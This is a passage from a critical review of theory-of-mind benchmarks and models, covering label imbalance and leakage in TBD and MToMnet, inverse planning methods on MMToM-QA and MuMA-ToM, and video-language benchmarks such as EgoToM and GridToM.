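On TBD, the trouble is the labels. Fan and colleagues published how often each one occurs in the 88 videos, and for every mind more than 99% are *null*. A program that always answers *null* has a recall of 1 on that label and a precision equal to its share, $p$. It scores zero on the other three labels, so

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For the common mind, $p$ is 0.9986 and the result is 0.250. The table compares this program's scores with those Fan and colleagues reported for random guessing, their simplest neural network and their full energy-based model.

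| Mind | Share of *null* | Always *null* | Random guessing | Simplest network | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m^1$ | 99.06% | 0.249 | 0.103 | 0.171 | 0.431 |
| $m^2$ | 99.07% | 0.249 | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.443 |
| $m^{12}$ | 99.66% | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.351 |
| $m^{21}$ | 99.58% | 0.249 | 0.101 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| $m^c$ | 99.86% | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.299 |

The shares are for all 88 videos, whereas the reported scores are for the 26 test videos. This seems to make little difference, because random guessing for $m^1$ should score 0.104 based on the full counts, and Fan and colleagues report 0.103.

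On the common mind, the simplest network gets exactly the same score as always answering *null*, so presumably it learned to do that. On the other four minds, it scores lower than always answering *null* would. Fan and colleagues also report precision averaged over the four labels, and this network gets 0.250 on all five minds. A program whose answers were unrelated to the video would get the same score, provided it sometimes used every label. Its precision on each label would equal that label's share of the data, and the four shares add up to 1, so their average is 0.250.

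The full model beats the constant answer on every mind, so it has learned something. Removing *null* makes it easier to judge how much. Perfect performance on *null* adds 0.25 to macro F1, so any score above that must come from the other three labels, which are the actual changes of belief. The average F1 on those three labels is therefore at least 0.24 for $m^1$, but it could be as low as 0.07 for the common mind.

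Macro F1 has a drawback here, too, because it counts rare labels as much as common ones. This keeps a program from scoring well by always predicting *null*, but it also lets a single frame change the score more than a better method does. The common mind has only six *disappear* labels in all 88 videos, so the test set probably contains about two. A model that found one of the two, without false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.67 on that label and gain 0.167 in macro F1. The full model beats the constant answer on that mind by only 0.049.

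### Two different tests called TBD

MToMnet's score of 0.488 and the energy-based model's 0.375 come from different tests. In the newer test, the data-loading code released by the University of Stuttgart team behind MToMnet pools the clips from all the recordings, shuffles them, and assigns 60% to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. Clips from the same recording therefore end up in both the training and test sets. The file also contains a list of 26 recordings, the number that Fan and colleagues held out, but the lines that use the list are disabled.

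The label counts also support this. Fan and colleagues counted 1,226 *update* labels for $m^1$ in the whole dataset. Bortoletto and colleagues list 2,907 in their training and test sets, and the validation set should bring this to about 3,600, roughly three times the original number. A likely explanation is that the clips overlap, so that one change of belief appears in several of them, but the code doesn't show how the team cut the clips from the recordings.

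If so, the leak is serious. Suppose each change appears in three clips. When one is in the test set, each of the other two has a 60% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is $1-0.4^2$, or 84%. The model would then have trained on almost the same frames, with the same label.

The 2024 test set also has a different mix of labels. *Null* makes up 43% of the labels for $m^1$ instead of 99%, so always answering *null* would give a macro F1 of only 0.15.

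MToMnet scores well above any constant answer on its own clips. The best constant answer is *update* for the two first-order minds and *null* for the two second-order ones, which scores between 0.17 and 0.22. The best linked model scores between 0.45 and 0.48. But because the score is an average over four labels, a model that could tell *update* from *null* perfectly but never recognised *occur* or *disappear* could score up to 0.50. So the model may have learned mainly whether something is changing.

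That would fit an odd feature of the released code. A TBD label concerns one object, such as the apple, and Bortoletto and colleagues describe the task as classifying the change for "a selected object". But the line that identifies this object for the model is commented out, and the model receives the boxes of all the objects instead. If the woman learned about the apple but not the keys in the same clip, the model could not give different answers for the two objects.

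This may not lower the model's score much. Fan and colleagues' counts work out at 1.3 labels per frame for each mind, so most frames probably have only one labelled object. But it does affect what the output means. The model predicts that her belief about something has changed, and only the label identifies that object as the apple.

### Scoring 97% on false beliefs without watching

The most striking results in the 2024 paper are about false beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues measured how often each version of MToMnet predicted the right label for the items in their test set that TBD marks as false beliefs. The table compares these scores with those of a program that always answers *null*.

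| Type of false belief | Test items | Labelled *null* | Always *null* | Unlinked MToMnet | Best linked MToMnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 103 | 100 | 97% | 49% | 78% |
| Second-order | 24 | 24 | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Both | 127 | 124 | 98% | 57% | 80% |

The program that doesn't use the video beats every version of MToMnet on every row. Bortoletto and colleagues noticed that nearly all of these labels are *null*. They point out that the training data contain more *update* than *null* labels for the first-order minds, which biases a model towards the wrong answer, and they credit the linked versions with overcoming this bias. The linked versions do overcome it, but a model can do that simply by predicting *null* more often.

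When a person has a false belief, the correct label is usually *null*, because the person hasn't learned of the change. Bortoletto and colleagues compare these items to the Sally-Anne test, but in that test the child has to say *where* Sally will look, and "the basket" is correct only because of what Sally saw earlier. In these items, the model only has to output *null*, meaning that the person's belief isn't changing at that moment, which is also true of most people with true beliefs.

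In any case, the model couldn't infer what someone saw earlier. It processes clips of five consecutive frames and keeps no memory between them. TBD's cameras recorded 25 frames a second, so each clip lasts a fifth of a second. While the woman is out of the room and her partner handles the apple, the model can detect her absence. This is a sensible use of visual access and gives the right label. But once she is back, a clip that short can't show that she was away when the apple moved.

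All the versions used the same data, so differences in data can't explain the jump from 49% to 78% in first-order false-belief accuracy. The versions with low false-belief accuracy also have low ordinary scores on one of the two first-order minds. The unlinked model, re-ranking, and exchanged states with cross-attention have macro F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.31 on one person's mind, and they score 49%, 35% and 43%, respectively, on first-order false beliefs. The other seven versions do reasonably well on both minds and score between 72% and 78% on false beliefs.

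So the false-belief scores mostly reflect whether a version works for both people at all. For instance, if person 1's network nearly always answered *update*, it would fail almost all of the 54 false beliefs in $m^1$, and even with every answer right for person 2, the total would be only about 48%. Linking the networks is useful because it fixes that failure, but the fix doesn't require any particular ability to infer false beliefs.

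The second-order scores are even less informative, because there are 24 items and the gap between 90% and 93% is less than one item. Bortoletto and colleagues also write that MToMnet predicts false beliefs "more accurately than previous approaches", but they publish false-belief scores only for versions of MToMnet.

TBD allows a better comparison. The same test set has 937 first-order *null* items in which the belief is true. If a model were right equally often on those and on the 100 in which it is false, whether the belief was true would make no difference to the model's accuracy. It would also help to have many more false-belief items in which the right answer is a change, such as when the man finds out that the teddy bear is gone, since the 2024 test set has three.

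### The case for gaze and pose

Gaze and posture may still help models infer what people think. On BOSS, the ablation tested only the faulty gaze data, which Bortoletto and colleagues could not repair. A program with accurate data on where the predictor was looking might do much better, but we can't tell from this dataset.

TBD is a fairer test in this respect because one participant in each pair wore an eye tracker, and the cues do seem to help there. The weakest version in the ablation scored 0.449, using video from the room and from the participants' glasses but no gaze, pose or boxes. With the room video, gaze and pose, the model scored 0.487, almost the same as its 0.488 with every input. Gaze and pose together also did better than either alone. The object boxes made little difference, although they accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on BOSS.

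The improvement is small, at 0.038, and the full model's average varied by about 0.022 between training runs. The leak between training and test clips could also have contributed, because a sequence of exact joint positions could help a model recognise a moment from its training clips. Still, this is the best evidence from either dataset that a model's predictions improve when it has information about what people are doing. Repeating the ablation with whole videos held out would show whether the improvement persists.

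The linked networks also beat the unlinked ones on both datasets, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. On BOSS the gain was 7.6 points, well above the likely error. But both models had the same 60 test videos and the same helpful boxes, and a link can improve guesses about which tool the task calls for just as well as guesses about what a person believes.

### What the cluster plots add

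Bortoletto and colleagues plotted the two networks' hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, so that long lists of numbers can be plotted in two dimensions. The separate clusters in these plots would probably appear even if the networks had learned exactly the same thing. Shuffling the order of a trained network's hidden numbers, and adjusting the next layer to match, leaves its predictions unchanged. But because the numbers are now in different positions, a plot of the original and shuffled versions would usually show two clusters. Different random starting weights have much the same effect.

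The plots also look much the same for every version of MToMnet, including a linked version with an accuracy of only 0.299 on BOSS, so whatever the separation reflects, it isn't enough to make the predictions right. A more useful analysis would take moments when the two people believe different things, such as when the apple is moved while the woman is out, and test whether a simple classifier can read each person's belief from the state of that person's network. The test should use videos that neither network has trained on.

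## Can beliefs be recovered by reasoning backwards from actions?

The networks trained on BOSS and TBD map images directly to labels, which makes it hard to tell what they base an answer on. Inverse planning infers beliefs and goals by finding which ones would make the observed actions sensible. It needs a model of how someone with a particular belief and goal would act, but in principle it needs no belief labels. It also handles false beliefs without special treatment, because people act on what they think is true.

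### Two actions in a kitchen

A woman walks into a kitchen, passes the fridge and goes to a cabinet. Let $a$ be that action, $b$ her belief and $g$ her goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of belief and goal:

$$P(b,g\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid b,g)\,P(b)\,P(g)}{\sum_{b',g'}P(a\mid b',g')\,P(b')\,P(g')}$$

The priors, $P(b)$ and $P(g)$, are the probabilities of the belief and the goal before she moves. The likelihood, $P(a\mid b,g)$, is the probability that she would act this way if she had that belief and goal. Dividing by the sum over all combinations makes the results add up to 1. For a series of actions, the likelihoods multiply.

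Suppose she wants either an apple or a glass. She knows the glasses are in the cabinet, and she believes either that the apple is in the fridge or that it is in the cabinet. The four combinations of goal and belief are equally likely at first. She has a 90% chance of going where her goal and belief would take her, and a 10% chance of going to the other place.

She then opens the cabinet, which contains glasses but no apple. If she wants a glass, there is a 90% chance that she takes one. If she wants the apple, there is a 90% chance that she leaves empty-handed.

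| She wants | She thought the apple was in | Before | Likelihood of the walk | After the walk | If she then leaves empty-handed | If she then takes a glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fridge | 25% | 0.1 | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Apple | Cabinet | 25% | 0.9 | 32% | 75% | 5% |
| Glass | Fridge | 25% | 0.9 | 32% | 8% | 47% |
| Glass | Cabinet | 25% | 0.9 | 32% | 8% | 47% |

Her walk to the cabinet would be unlikely only if she wanted the apple and thought it was somewhere else. The walk raises the probability that she thinks the apple is in the cabinet from 50% to just 64%, because she may be going there for a glass. If we already knew that she wanted the apple, the probability would be 90%.

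If she leaves the cabinet empty-handed, there is an 83% chance that she wanted the apple and the same chance that she thought it was in the cabinet. We have inferred a false belief knowing only that the apple isn't in the cabinet. If she takes a glass instead, we can be 94% sure that she wanted one. But the probability that she thought the apple was in the cabinet falls back to 52%, because her actions are evidence only of beliefs that affected what she did.

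Observing more actions usually helps, but Doering and colleagues point out that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. She might have been looking for a plate or checking the cabinet for ants. The calculation can only compare explanations that someone has included.

The likelihoods come from an assumption that people act more or less rationally. For their simulated pedestrians, Doering and colleagues use a rule in which a step to place $v$ becomes less likely the further $v$ is from the goal:

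$$P(v\mid g)\propto e^{-\beta\,\text{dist}(g,v)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the pedestrian takes the efficient route. If one step leaves a distance of 1 and another leaves a distance of 3, a pedestrian with $\beta=1$ takes the better step 88% of the time, and one with $\beta=0$ chooses at random. The inferred belief depends heavily on how reliable the person is assumed to be. If the woman in the kitchen were so absent-minded that each 90% in the example became 60%, her leaving the cabinet empty-handed would raise the probability of the false belief to only 56%.

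### Food trucks

In the classic demonstration, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present a model that infers together what a person believes, wants and can see. It builds on an approach that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) and extended in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) to infer beliefs and desires together.

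In the experiments, people watched a cartoon character walk around a map with two parking lots, where up to three kinds of food truck might be parked. They then rated which trucks he had expected to find and which food he preferred. In one display, he can see a Korean truck but walks on to check the other lot, presumably because he hopes for something he likes better. If he finds a second kind there and comes back to the Korean truck, the best explanation is that he wanted the third kind and thought it might be in the other lot, although it never appears on the screen.

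The model's inferences closely matched people's ratings, which is good evidence that people do something like inverse planning when they watch such displays. The match isn't evidence that people's inferences are accurate, because a cartoon character has no real beliefs to compare them with.

### Characters with known minds

To mark answers as right or wrong, researchers need to know the characters' beliefs and goals. They use VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments in which a planning program controls each character. The program stores the character's goal and a probability for each place where an object might be, so researchers don't have to rely on people to report their beliefs, as BOSS does, or to judge beliefs from video, as TBD does.

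In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this simulator to make 134 videos of a character searching for household objects. Each of their 600 questions comes with a clip, two possible answers, and a text that lists what is in every container and describes the character's actions. Half of the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. In one belief question, Jennifer is about to open a living-room cabinet. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? The right answer is yes, although the cabinet contains no cupcake.

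People answered 93.0% of a sample of 120 questions correctly. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 94% when the object was in the container that the character was about to open, and 13% when it wasn't. A program that reports the object's real location would show the same pattern. When a character had opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V identified her goal correctly only 4% of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated an object inside the container as her goal.

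*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) puts two characters in the apartment. It has 225 episodes, two-thirds of them with conversation, and 900 three-choice questions. A third of the questions are about a character's belief about the world, a third about social goals (helping, hindering or acting independently), and a third about what one character thinks the other wants.

In one episode, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. Her actions fit both a deliberate deception and an honest mistake, so the question includes the fact that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet and asks about her social goal. Jin and colleagues' belief questions similarly include an assumed goal. Supplying this information makes the answers much clearer, but it removes a large part of the problem. In the kitchen example, being told that the woman wants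 the apple reveals more about her belief than watching her walk past the fridge.

People scored 93.5% on a sample of 90 questions from MuMA-ToM, and did worst on questions about what one character thinks another wants (87.1%). Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general model that Shi and colleagues tested, scored 56.4%; guessing would give 33%.

### Language models as planners

An inverse planner must calculate how likely each action would be under every combination of belief and goal, which is slow in an apartment with dozens of objects and containers. Jin and colleagues' method, BIP-ALM, estimates these likelihoods with a small language model. It converts the video and text into statements such as "the apple is in the fridge", then gives the language model the state of the apartment, a possible goal and a list of places where the character might think the object is. It uses the probability that the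 language model assigns to the character's actual next action as the likelihood.

In one example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains no water glass. BIP-ALM rated this action 1.82 times as likely if she wanted a water glass and thought there was one inside than if she thought there wasn't. With equal priors, that gives the right answer a 65% probability. The answer counts as fully correct because the score depends only on which option has the higher probability.

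BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA, but it relied heavily on data from the simulator. Besides the text, it received depth images, exact outlines of every object and exact body poses. Jin and colleagues also trained its language model on 20,000 examples of the simulator's states, beliefs, goals and actions. Without that training, the same version scored 59.7%.

Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP, extends the idea to two characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts the actions from the video, and GPT-4o combines them with the text and estimates how likely each action and remark would be. LIMP therefore needs neither the simulator's outlines nor training on its characters. It scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, while GPT-4o alone scored 50.6%. When Shi and colleagues used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the likelihoods instead, the score fell to 33.0%, no better than guessing. The small model could not predict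 how someone trying to hinder another person would behave. So Bayes' rule helps only if the language model can already predict people's actions well.

Both methods need a researcher to decide in advance which mental states matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that choice. Their program starts with the most recent action and as few mental states as possible. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds a variable, such as a goal, or an earlier action. It compares the possible models using

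$$U=-H-\alpha n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), $n$ is the number of mental states in the model, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each. In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses. The first model includes what the florist may have seen but not what she does next, so it gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. The program then adds her goal and her next action, which is to start making a bouquet with them. This is a sensible way to decide what to consider, but it rewards confidence. The search can stop at a model that is confident and wrong.

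*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes another way to use larger models, in which a small language model trained on the simulator's behaviour guides a large one without that training. The large model can have up to 405 billion weights. Performance improved with its size, and a small model with 4 billion weights could still guide it.

### PIP-ToM and the current scores

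PIP-ToM, introduced by Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, has the best published scores on both benchmarks. It adds two steps to inverse planning. First, it keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard, said and done. This works much like a last-seen table, except that it also includes remarks. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, PIP-ToM records that she said so, but not that the carrot is there.

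PIP-ToM then adjusts the likelihoods by checking what each possible answer claims about a character's mind against the relevant events. It multiplies the likelihood by a number above 1 when events support the claim and below 1 when they contradict it. For evidence from a character's behaviour, these multipliers range from about 0.34 to 1.75. Liao and colleagues set them by hand, so the results are useful for ranking the answers but are not necessarily true probabilities. Raising every multiplier to the power of 0.75 or 1.25 changed the overall scores by no more than two percentage points.

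The table includes PDDL-Mind, which tracks states and beliefs from written descriptions of events and does not use inverse planning. Every entry except guessing and people used GPT-5.4 or an older OpenAI model for at least part of the work.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | What it receives besides raw video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | n/a |
| People | 93.0% | 93.5% | The benchmark's text |
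| BIP-ALM | 76.7% | 33.9% | Text; on MMToM-QA, also depth, exact outlines and poses, and training on the simulator |
| LIMP | 55.3% | 76.6% | Text |
| AutoToM | 83.0% | 81.4% | Text and video already combined into one written record |
| PDDL-Mind | 88.4% | 88.0% | Written descriptions of events, instead of video |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 73.8% | 85.5% | A written account of events |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 94.6% | A written record of events, and rules for each type of question |

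PIP-ToM's lead over people is too small to mean much, because people answered only a sample of the questions. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on MMToM-QA comes almost entirely from the goal questions. GPT-5.4 alone scored 98.0% on the belief questions, about the same as people, but 49.7% on the goal questions, which is no better than guessing. With PIP-ToM, it scored 99.7% on the belief questions and 91.3% on the goal questions.

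None of the highest scores measures understanding of raw video. PIP-ToM starts from an ordered list of events, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how mistakes in that list affect it. AutoToM uses BIP-ALM's procedure to prepare its written record for MMToM-QA, so it presumably benefits from exact outlines and poses, as BIP-ALM does.

This preparation can have a large effect. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on MuMA-ToM when Shi and colleagues gave it video frames, and 63.6% when the AutoToM researchers gave it the combined written record, though the model version and prompts may have differed too. Errors in the record can also lead LIMP to wrong inferences. In one episode, Gemini wrongly reported that Michael took wine from a bathroom cabinet. LIMP then inferred that the wine had been there, and wrongly classified the woman who had misled him as trying to help.

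The text also accounts for much of the performance that one might credit to video. On MMToM-QA, people scored 82.5% with the text alone and 68.9% with the video alone. BIP-ALM scored 70.5% with the text alone, and adding the video raised its score by about six points. On the belief questions, the video didn't help BIP-ALM, which scored 82.3% without it and 80.3% with it.

### How much inference do the belief questions need?

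Because of how Jin and colleagues define their question types, a program could answer all 300 belief questions correctly by checking only whether the character is about to open the container. In 200 of the questions she is about to open it, and the right answer is always that she thinks the object is inside. In the other 100 she has passed the container without checking it, and the right answer is always that she thinks the object isn't there. Even a program that always answered "she thinks it's there" would score 67%, while GPT-4o scored 56%.

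That check is a crude form of inverse planning, since people tend to open containers that they think hold what they want. But it doesn't require any record of what the character has seen. Liao and colleagues' experiments support this reading. When they removed the separate stores from the GPT-4o version of PIP-ToM, its score on the belief questions fell only from 99.7% to 97.7%, while its score on the goal questions fell from 90.3% to 76.0%.

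They also tested a version that answers by matching events to the claims directly, and uses inverse planning only when it finds no useful match. Matching was enough for 290 of MMToM-QA's 300 belief questions, and it answered all 290 correctly. On the 185 goal questions where matching was possible, it scored only 66%, compared with 88% for the full method. On MuMA-ToM's questions about what one character thinks another wants, matching scored 76% and the full method 97%. Reasoning backwards from actions clearly helps with these harder questions, but it is hardly necessary for MMToM-QA's belief questions.

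The wording of the questions also makes belief sound more definite than it is. In one question, Elizabeth opens the oven and four cabinets, then heads for the fridge. If she wants wine, the right answer is that she thinks there is wine in the fridge. But after five failed searches, she may think only that the fridge is worth checking. The simulator could represent that uncertainty, but the only two answers offered are that she thinks there is wine inside or that she thinks there isn't.

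Liao and colleagues built a better test of false belief from 50 written stories. In each, a character sees an object at one location, and someone then moves it to one of two other locations. The character either sees the move or misses it. The two destinations and two viewing conditions give four matched versions of each story, including the true-belief controls that BOSS lacks. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o and received the complete list of events.

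| Method | Object's real location | Character's belief | Belief right in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57.0% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 100% | 61.0% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

Without its stores, PIP-ToM was right every time the character saw the move but only 22% of the time when the character missed it. In all 78 of its errors on the missed moves, it gave the object's real location. AutoToM scores 83% on MMToM-QA but was right about all four versions of only 9 out of 50 stories.

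PIP-ToM's own success is less surprising, because its store leaves out events that the character couldn't observe, which is what the test requires. The result shows that this rule works when a program has an accurate list of events. A video system would first have to work out from the pixels who saw what.

### When the method matches the simulator

Labelling MMToM-QA with a simulator avoids the delays and guesses of human labelling, but Jin and colleagues infer a character's beliefs rather than copying them directly. They use what they call an "ideal observer", a program with access to everything the character has observed and to the planner that controls her. It simulates what she would do under each possible belief and goal, and keeps those that fit her behaviour. Jin and colleagues take the right answer from the ones it keeps and the wrong answer from the ones it rules out.

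A program with perfect information therefore produced the answer key by inverse planning, and a high score shows that a method's answers match the program's. This is reasonable to measure if people behave like the planner, but it gives inverse planning an advantage over other methods. Doering and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage in their simulation. The simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path to a destination, and the researchers treat the performance of an inverse planner that assumes such paths as an approximate upper limit.

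The results for BIP-ALM and LIMP suggest that good scores depend on such a match. Each does well on the benchmark its designers built and only slightly better than guessing on the other. BIP-ALM was designed for one character, so it cannot represent one character helping or hindering another. LIMP's 55.3% on MMToM-QA is harder to explain, since a method designed for two characters should also handle one.

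MuMA-ToM's characters also follow simpler rules than people do. A character who is unsure where an object is asks for help if the other character is in the same room. The other character answers according to its social goal, and if that goal is to hinder, it says something that contradicts its own belief. A real person who wanted to mislead Kevin might give a vague answer, change the subject or tell a misleading truth. Someone might also direct him to the wrong cabinet because she wasn't listening. Models that do well on these episodes have learned, or were built with, a simple relationship between belief and speech that real conversations often lack.

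The best evidence that inverse planning works on human behavior, and not just on behavior generated by a planner, comes from a small additional test by Jin and colleagues. Three people who had never used the system controlled the characters themselves, searching for assigned objects in two apartments that weren't in BIP-ALM's training data. On 120 questions about 40 of these videos, BIP-ALM scored 77.0%, about the same as on the main test, while GPT-4V scored 48.9%. So BIP-ALM's performance doesn't depend on the exact way the planner behaves. But the participants had a single clear goal and few distractions, which makes people unusually easy to predict. And since Jin and colleagues generated the questions the same way as before, the answers describe what a rational searcher would have believed, which may not be what these three people believed.

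## How well do video-language models answer questions about beliefs?

The questions in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM are in words, as are those in the benchmarks researchers use to test general video-language models on recordings of real people. The model receives some frames from a video and a question, and has to pick an answer from a short list. Researchers usually test it without training it on the benchmark.

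### The question and its wrong answers

A question about the apple might be "Where does the woman think the apple is?", with the options "in the bag", "in the drawer", "in the fridge" and "in the sink". Random guessing would score 25%. The most important wrong option is "in the drawer", because the apple really is there. Without it, a model could answer correctly just by picking the only listed place where the apple had ever been. Adding an implausible fifth option, such as "on the moon", would lower the chance score to 20% without making the question harder.

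Multiple-choice questions avoid several problems with labelling every frame. An option can express any belief that fits in a sentence, whereas BOSS has a fixed list of 27 objects. Researchers choose which moments to ask about, so they can avoid a test where 99% of the answers are *null*. If they shuffle the options, a model that always picks the same letter scores no better than chance.

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can tell when a belief changed, or whether it would produce the right answer without seeing it listed. The questions also give information away. In one film question, a woman doesn't protect herself from a man, and the model has to say why. The right answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him. Someone who has never seen the film learns from the question that he attacked her, and could probably guess the rest.

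### The main benchmarks

Four benchmarks use different kinds of video. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) has questions about what a person wearing a camera believes, wants and will do next. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has 2,335 questions about 168 short films. GridToM, introduced in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows coloured triangles moving between rooms. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of everyday social situations.

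The table gives the highest score for an unmodified model with video input. For EgoToM, it counts only tests with frames from the whole lead-up to the moment in question, because *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models only that way. Two older models scored slightly higher with less video. In each benchmark, people answered only a sample of the questions.

| Benchmark | What the score covers | Chance | People | Best model | Published |
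|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM | Belief questions | 25% | about 70% | 51.3% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-VL 235B) | March 2026 |
| MoMentS | Seven abilities, including belief | 25% | 86.3% | 67.7% (LLaVA-Video 72B) | 2025 |
| GridToM | First-order belief, both scenes of a pair right | 25% | 99.8% | 23.6% (Qwen2-VL 7B) | 2025 |
| PsycheMME | Eight abilities, no separate belief score | n/a | 84.8% | 85.7% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | October 2026 |

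On PsycheMME, the best model now performs about as well as people. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.1%, so strong performance isn't limited to one model. The tested ability closest to inferring beliefs is "psychological understanding", which covers people's mental states and their causes. Gemini scored 82.2% on it and people 82.8%. People are still clearly better at judging when to step into a conversation, scoring 79.4% against 66.7% for the best models.

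The low scores on MoMentS and GridToM come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Two other benchmarks extend the format to groups. SoMi-ToM tests models on embodied agents from both a first-person and a third-person view. The view matters because a first-person recording shows roughly what one agent could see, while a third-person recording also shows things the agent missed, which a model must set aside. MeetingToM (July 2026) uses the AMI Meeting Corpus, a collection of recorded meetings. MeetingToM's dataset page still listed the data as "Coming Soon" in August 2026.

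### EgoToM and the belief behind the next action

The belief labels in EgoToM come from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. The videos are from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings in which human narrators had already described each action in a line of text. Using all the lines for a five-minute clip, GPT-4-Turbo picked a moment when the camera wearer moved on to something new, then generated the wearer's goal, the next three actions, and the belief that led to them. In the example in Li, Veerabadran and colleagues' instructions, someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the belief is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye.

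GPT-4-Turbo was given the correct answers, but only the lines up to the chosen moment, and wrote three wrong options. Each described another belief that the wearer might plausibly have had, with actions to match. The researchers then filtered the questions automatically and checked the rest by hand, which left 334 questions about belief.

This is inverse planning again, done by a language model whose input includes what happens next. Nobody asked the wearer why they trimmed the thread, and it may have been because the end was frayed. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a wearer can reasonably hold several beliefs at once, which may partly explain why people score only about 70%. The human score is also rather rough, because it comes from four people inside Meta who watched the videos at 1.5 times normal speed.

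The tested model sees only what came before the chosen moment, so answering a belief question is much like predicting the next action. Answers to the two kinds of question were written in pairs, and models tended to get both right or both wrong.

On EgoToM, models hardly benefit from seeing earlier footage when they answer belief questions, even though a false belief usually depends on something that happened earlier. GPT-4-Turbo scored about 50% with the last frame alone, 53% with frames from the last 30 seconds, and 45% with frames from the whole lead-up. VideoLLaMA2 72B scored highest with the last frame (54%) and lowest with the whole lead-up (46%). These figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues read them off the charts in *EgoToM*.

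The way models receive video explains some of this. GPT-4-Turbo got 20 frames regardless of the video's length. Over a lead-up of two and a half to four and a half minutes, those frames are about 8 to 14 seconds apart, which is long enough for someone to move an apple to a drawer between them. But people didn't benefit from seeing more video either, scoring about the same with 30 seconds as with five seconds.

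A single frame can't show what somebody missed earlier. If models do about as well with one frame as with many, their correct answers probably depend mostly on how the task looks at that moment. In one EgoToM question, the right answer is that the camera wearer believes a computer's CPU assembly needs more components. If parts are visibly missing, a model can get this right by describing the computer. EgoToM doesn't require the belief to be false, and it has no matched scenes in which the computer looks the same but the wearer's belief differs.

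Progress on these questions has been slow. With frames from the whole lead-up, GPT-4-Turbo scored 45% on belief and 42% on next actions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 51.3% and 55.6%. Liu and colleagues tested on 70% of the questions, including about 234 on belief. A score near 50% therefore has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so the gain on belief could easily be noise. The highest published belief score, 59.8%, came from a version of Qwen2.5-VL 72B whose internal activations Liu and colleagues altered.

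### GridToM and the true-belief control

GridToM has matched true-belief and false-belief scenes. Each video shows a 10-by-7 grid with three rooms and two triangles. In one example, the white triangle goes into the red room and shuts the door while the yellow one watches. The yellow triangle then goes into the green room, shutting the door behind it in the false-belief version and leaving the door open in the true-belief version. The white triangle then moves to the purple room.

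The question is which room the yellow triangle believes the white triangle is in. The right answer is "red" if the green door is shut and "purple" if it is open. Both versions have the same question and the same two options, and differ only in the story.

The dataset combines 27 maps, two starting positions, two orientations and six sequences of movement to make 648 pairs, of which Li, Liu and colleagues used 500 for testing. Models received seven frames from each video. In the main condition, they also received a written account of the events, including whether the yellow triangle could see out of its room.

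In the table, the "neither right" column is calculated from the other three. The last two rows are for imaginary programs.

| Who answered | Input | True belief | False belief | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Text and video | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Text and video | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | Text and video | 16.8% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
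| Qwen2-VL 7B | Text and video | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | Text and video | 68.4% | 43.8% | 13.4% | 1.2% |
| People | Video | 84.6% | 99.8% | 84.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Video | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "mistaken" | n/a | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
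| Coin flips | n/a | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

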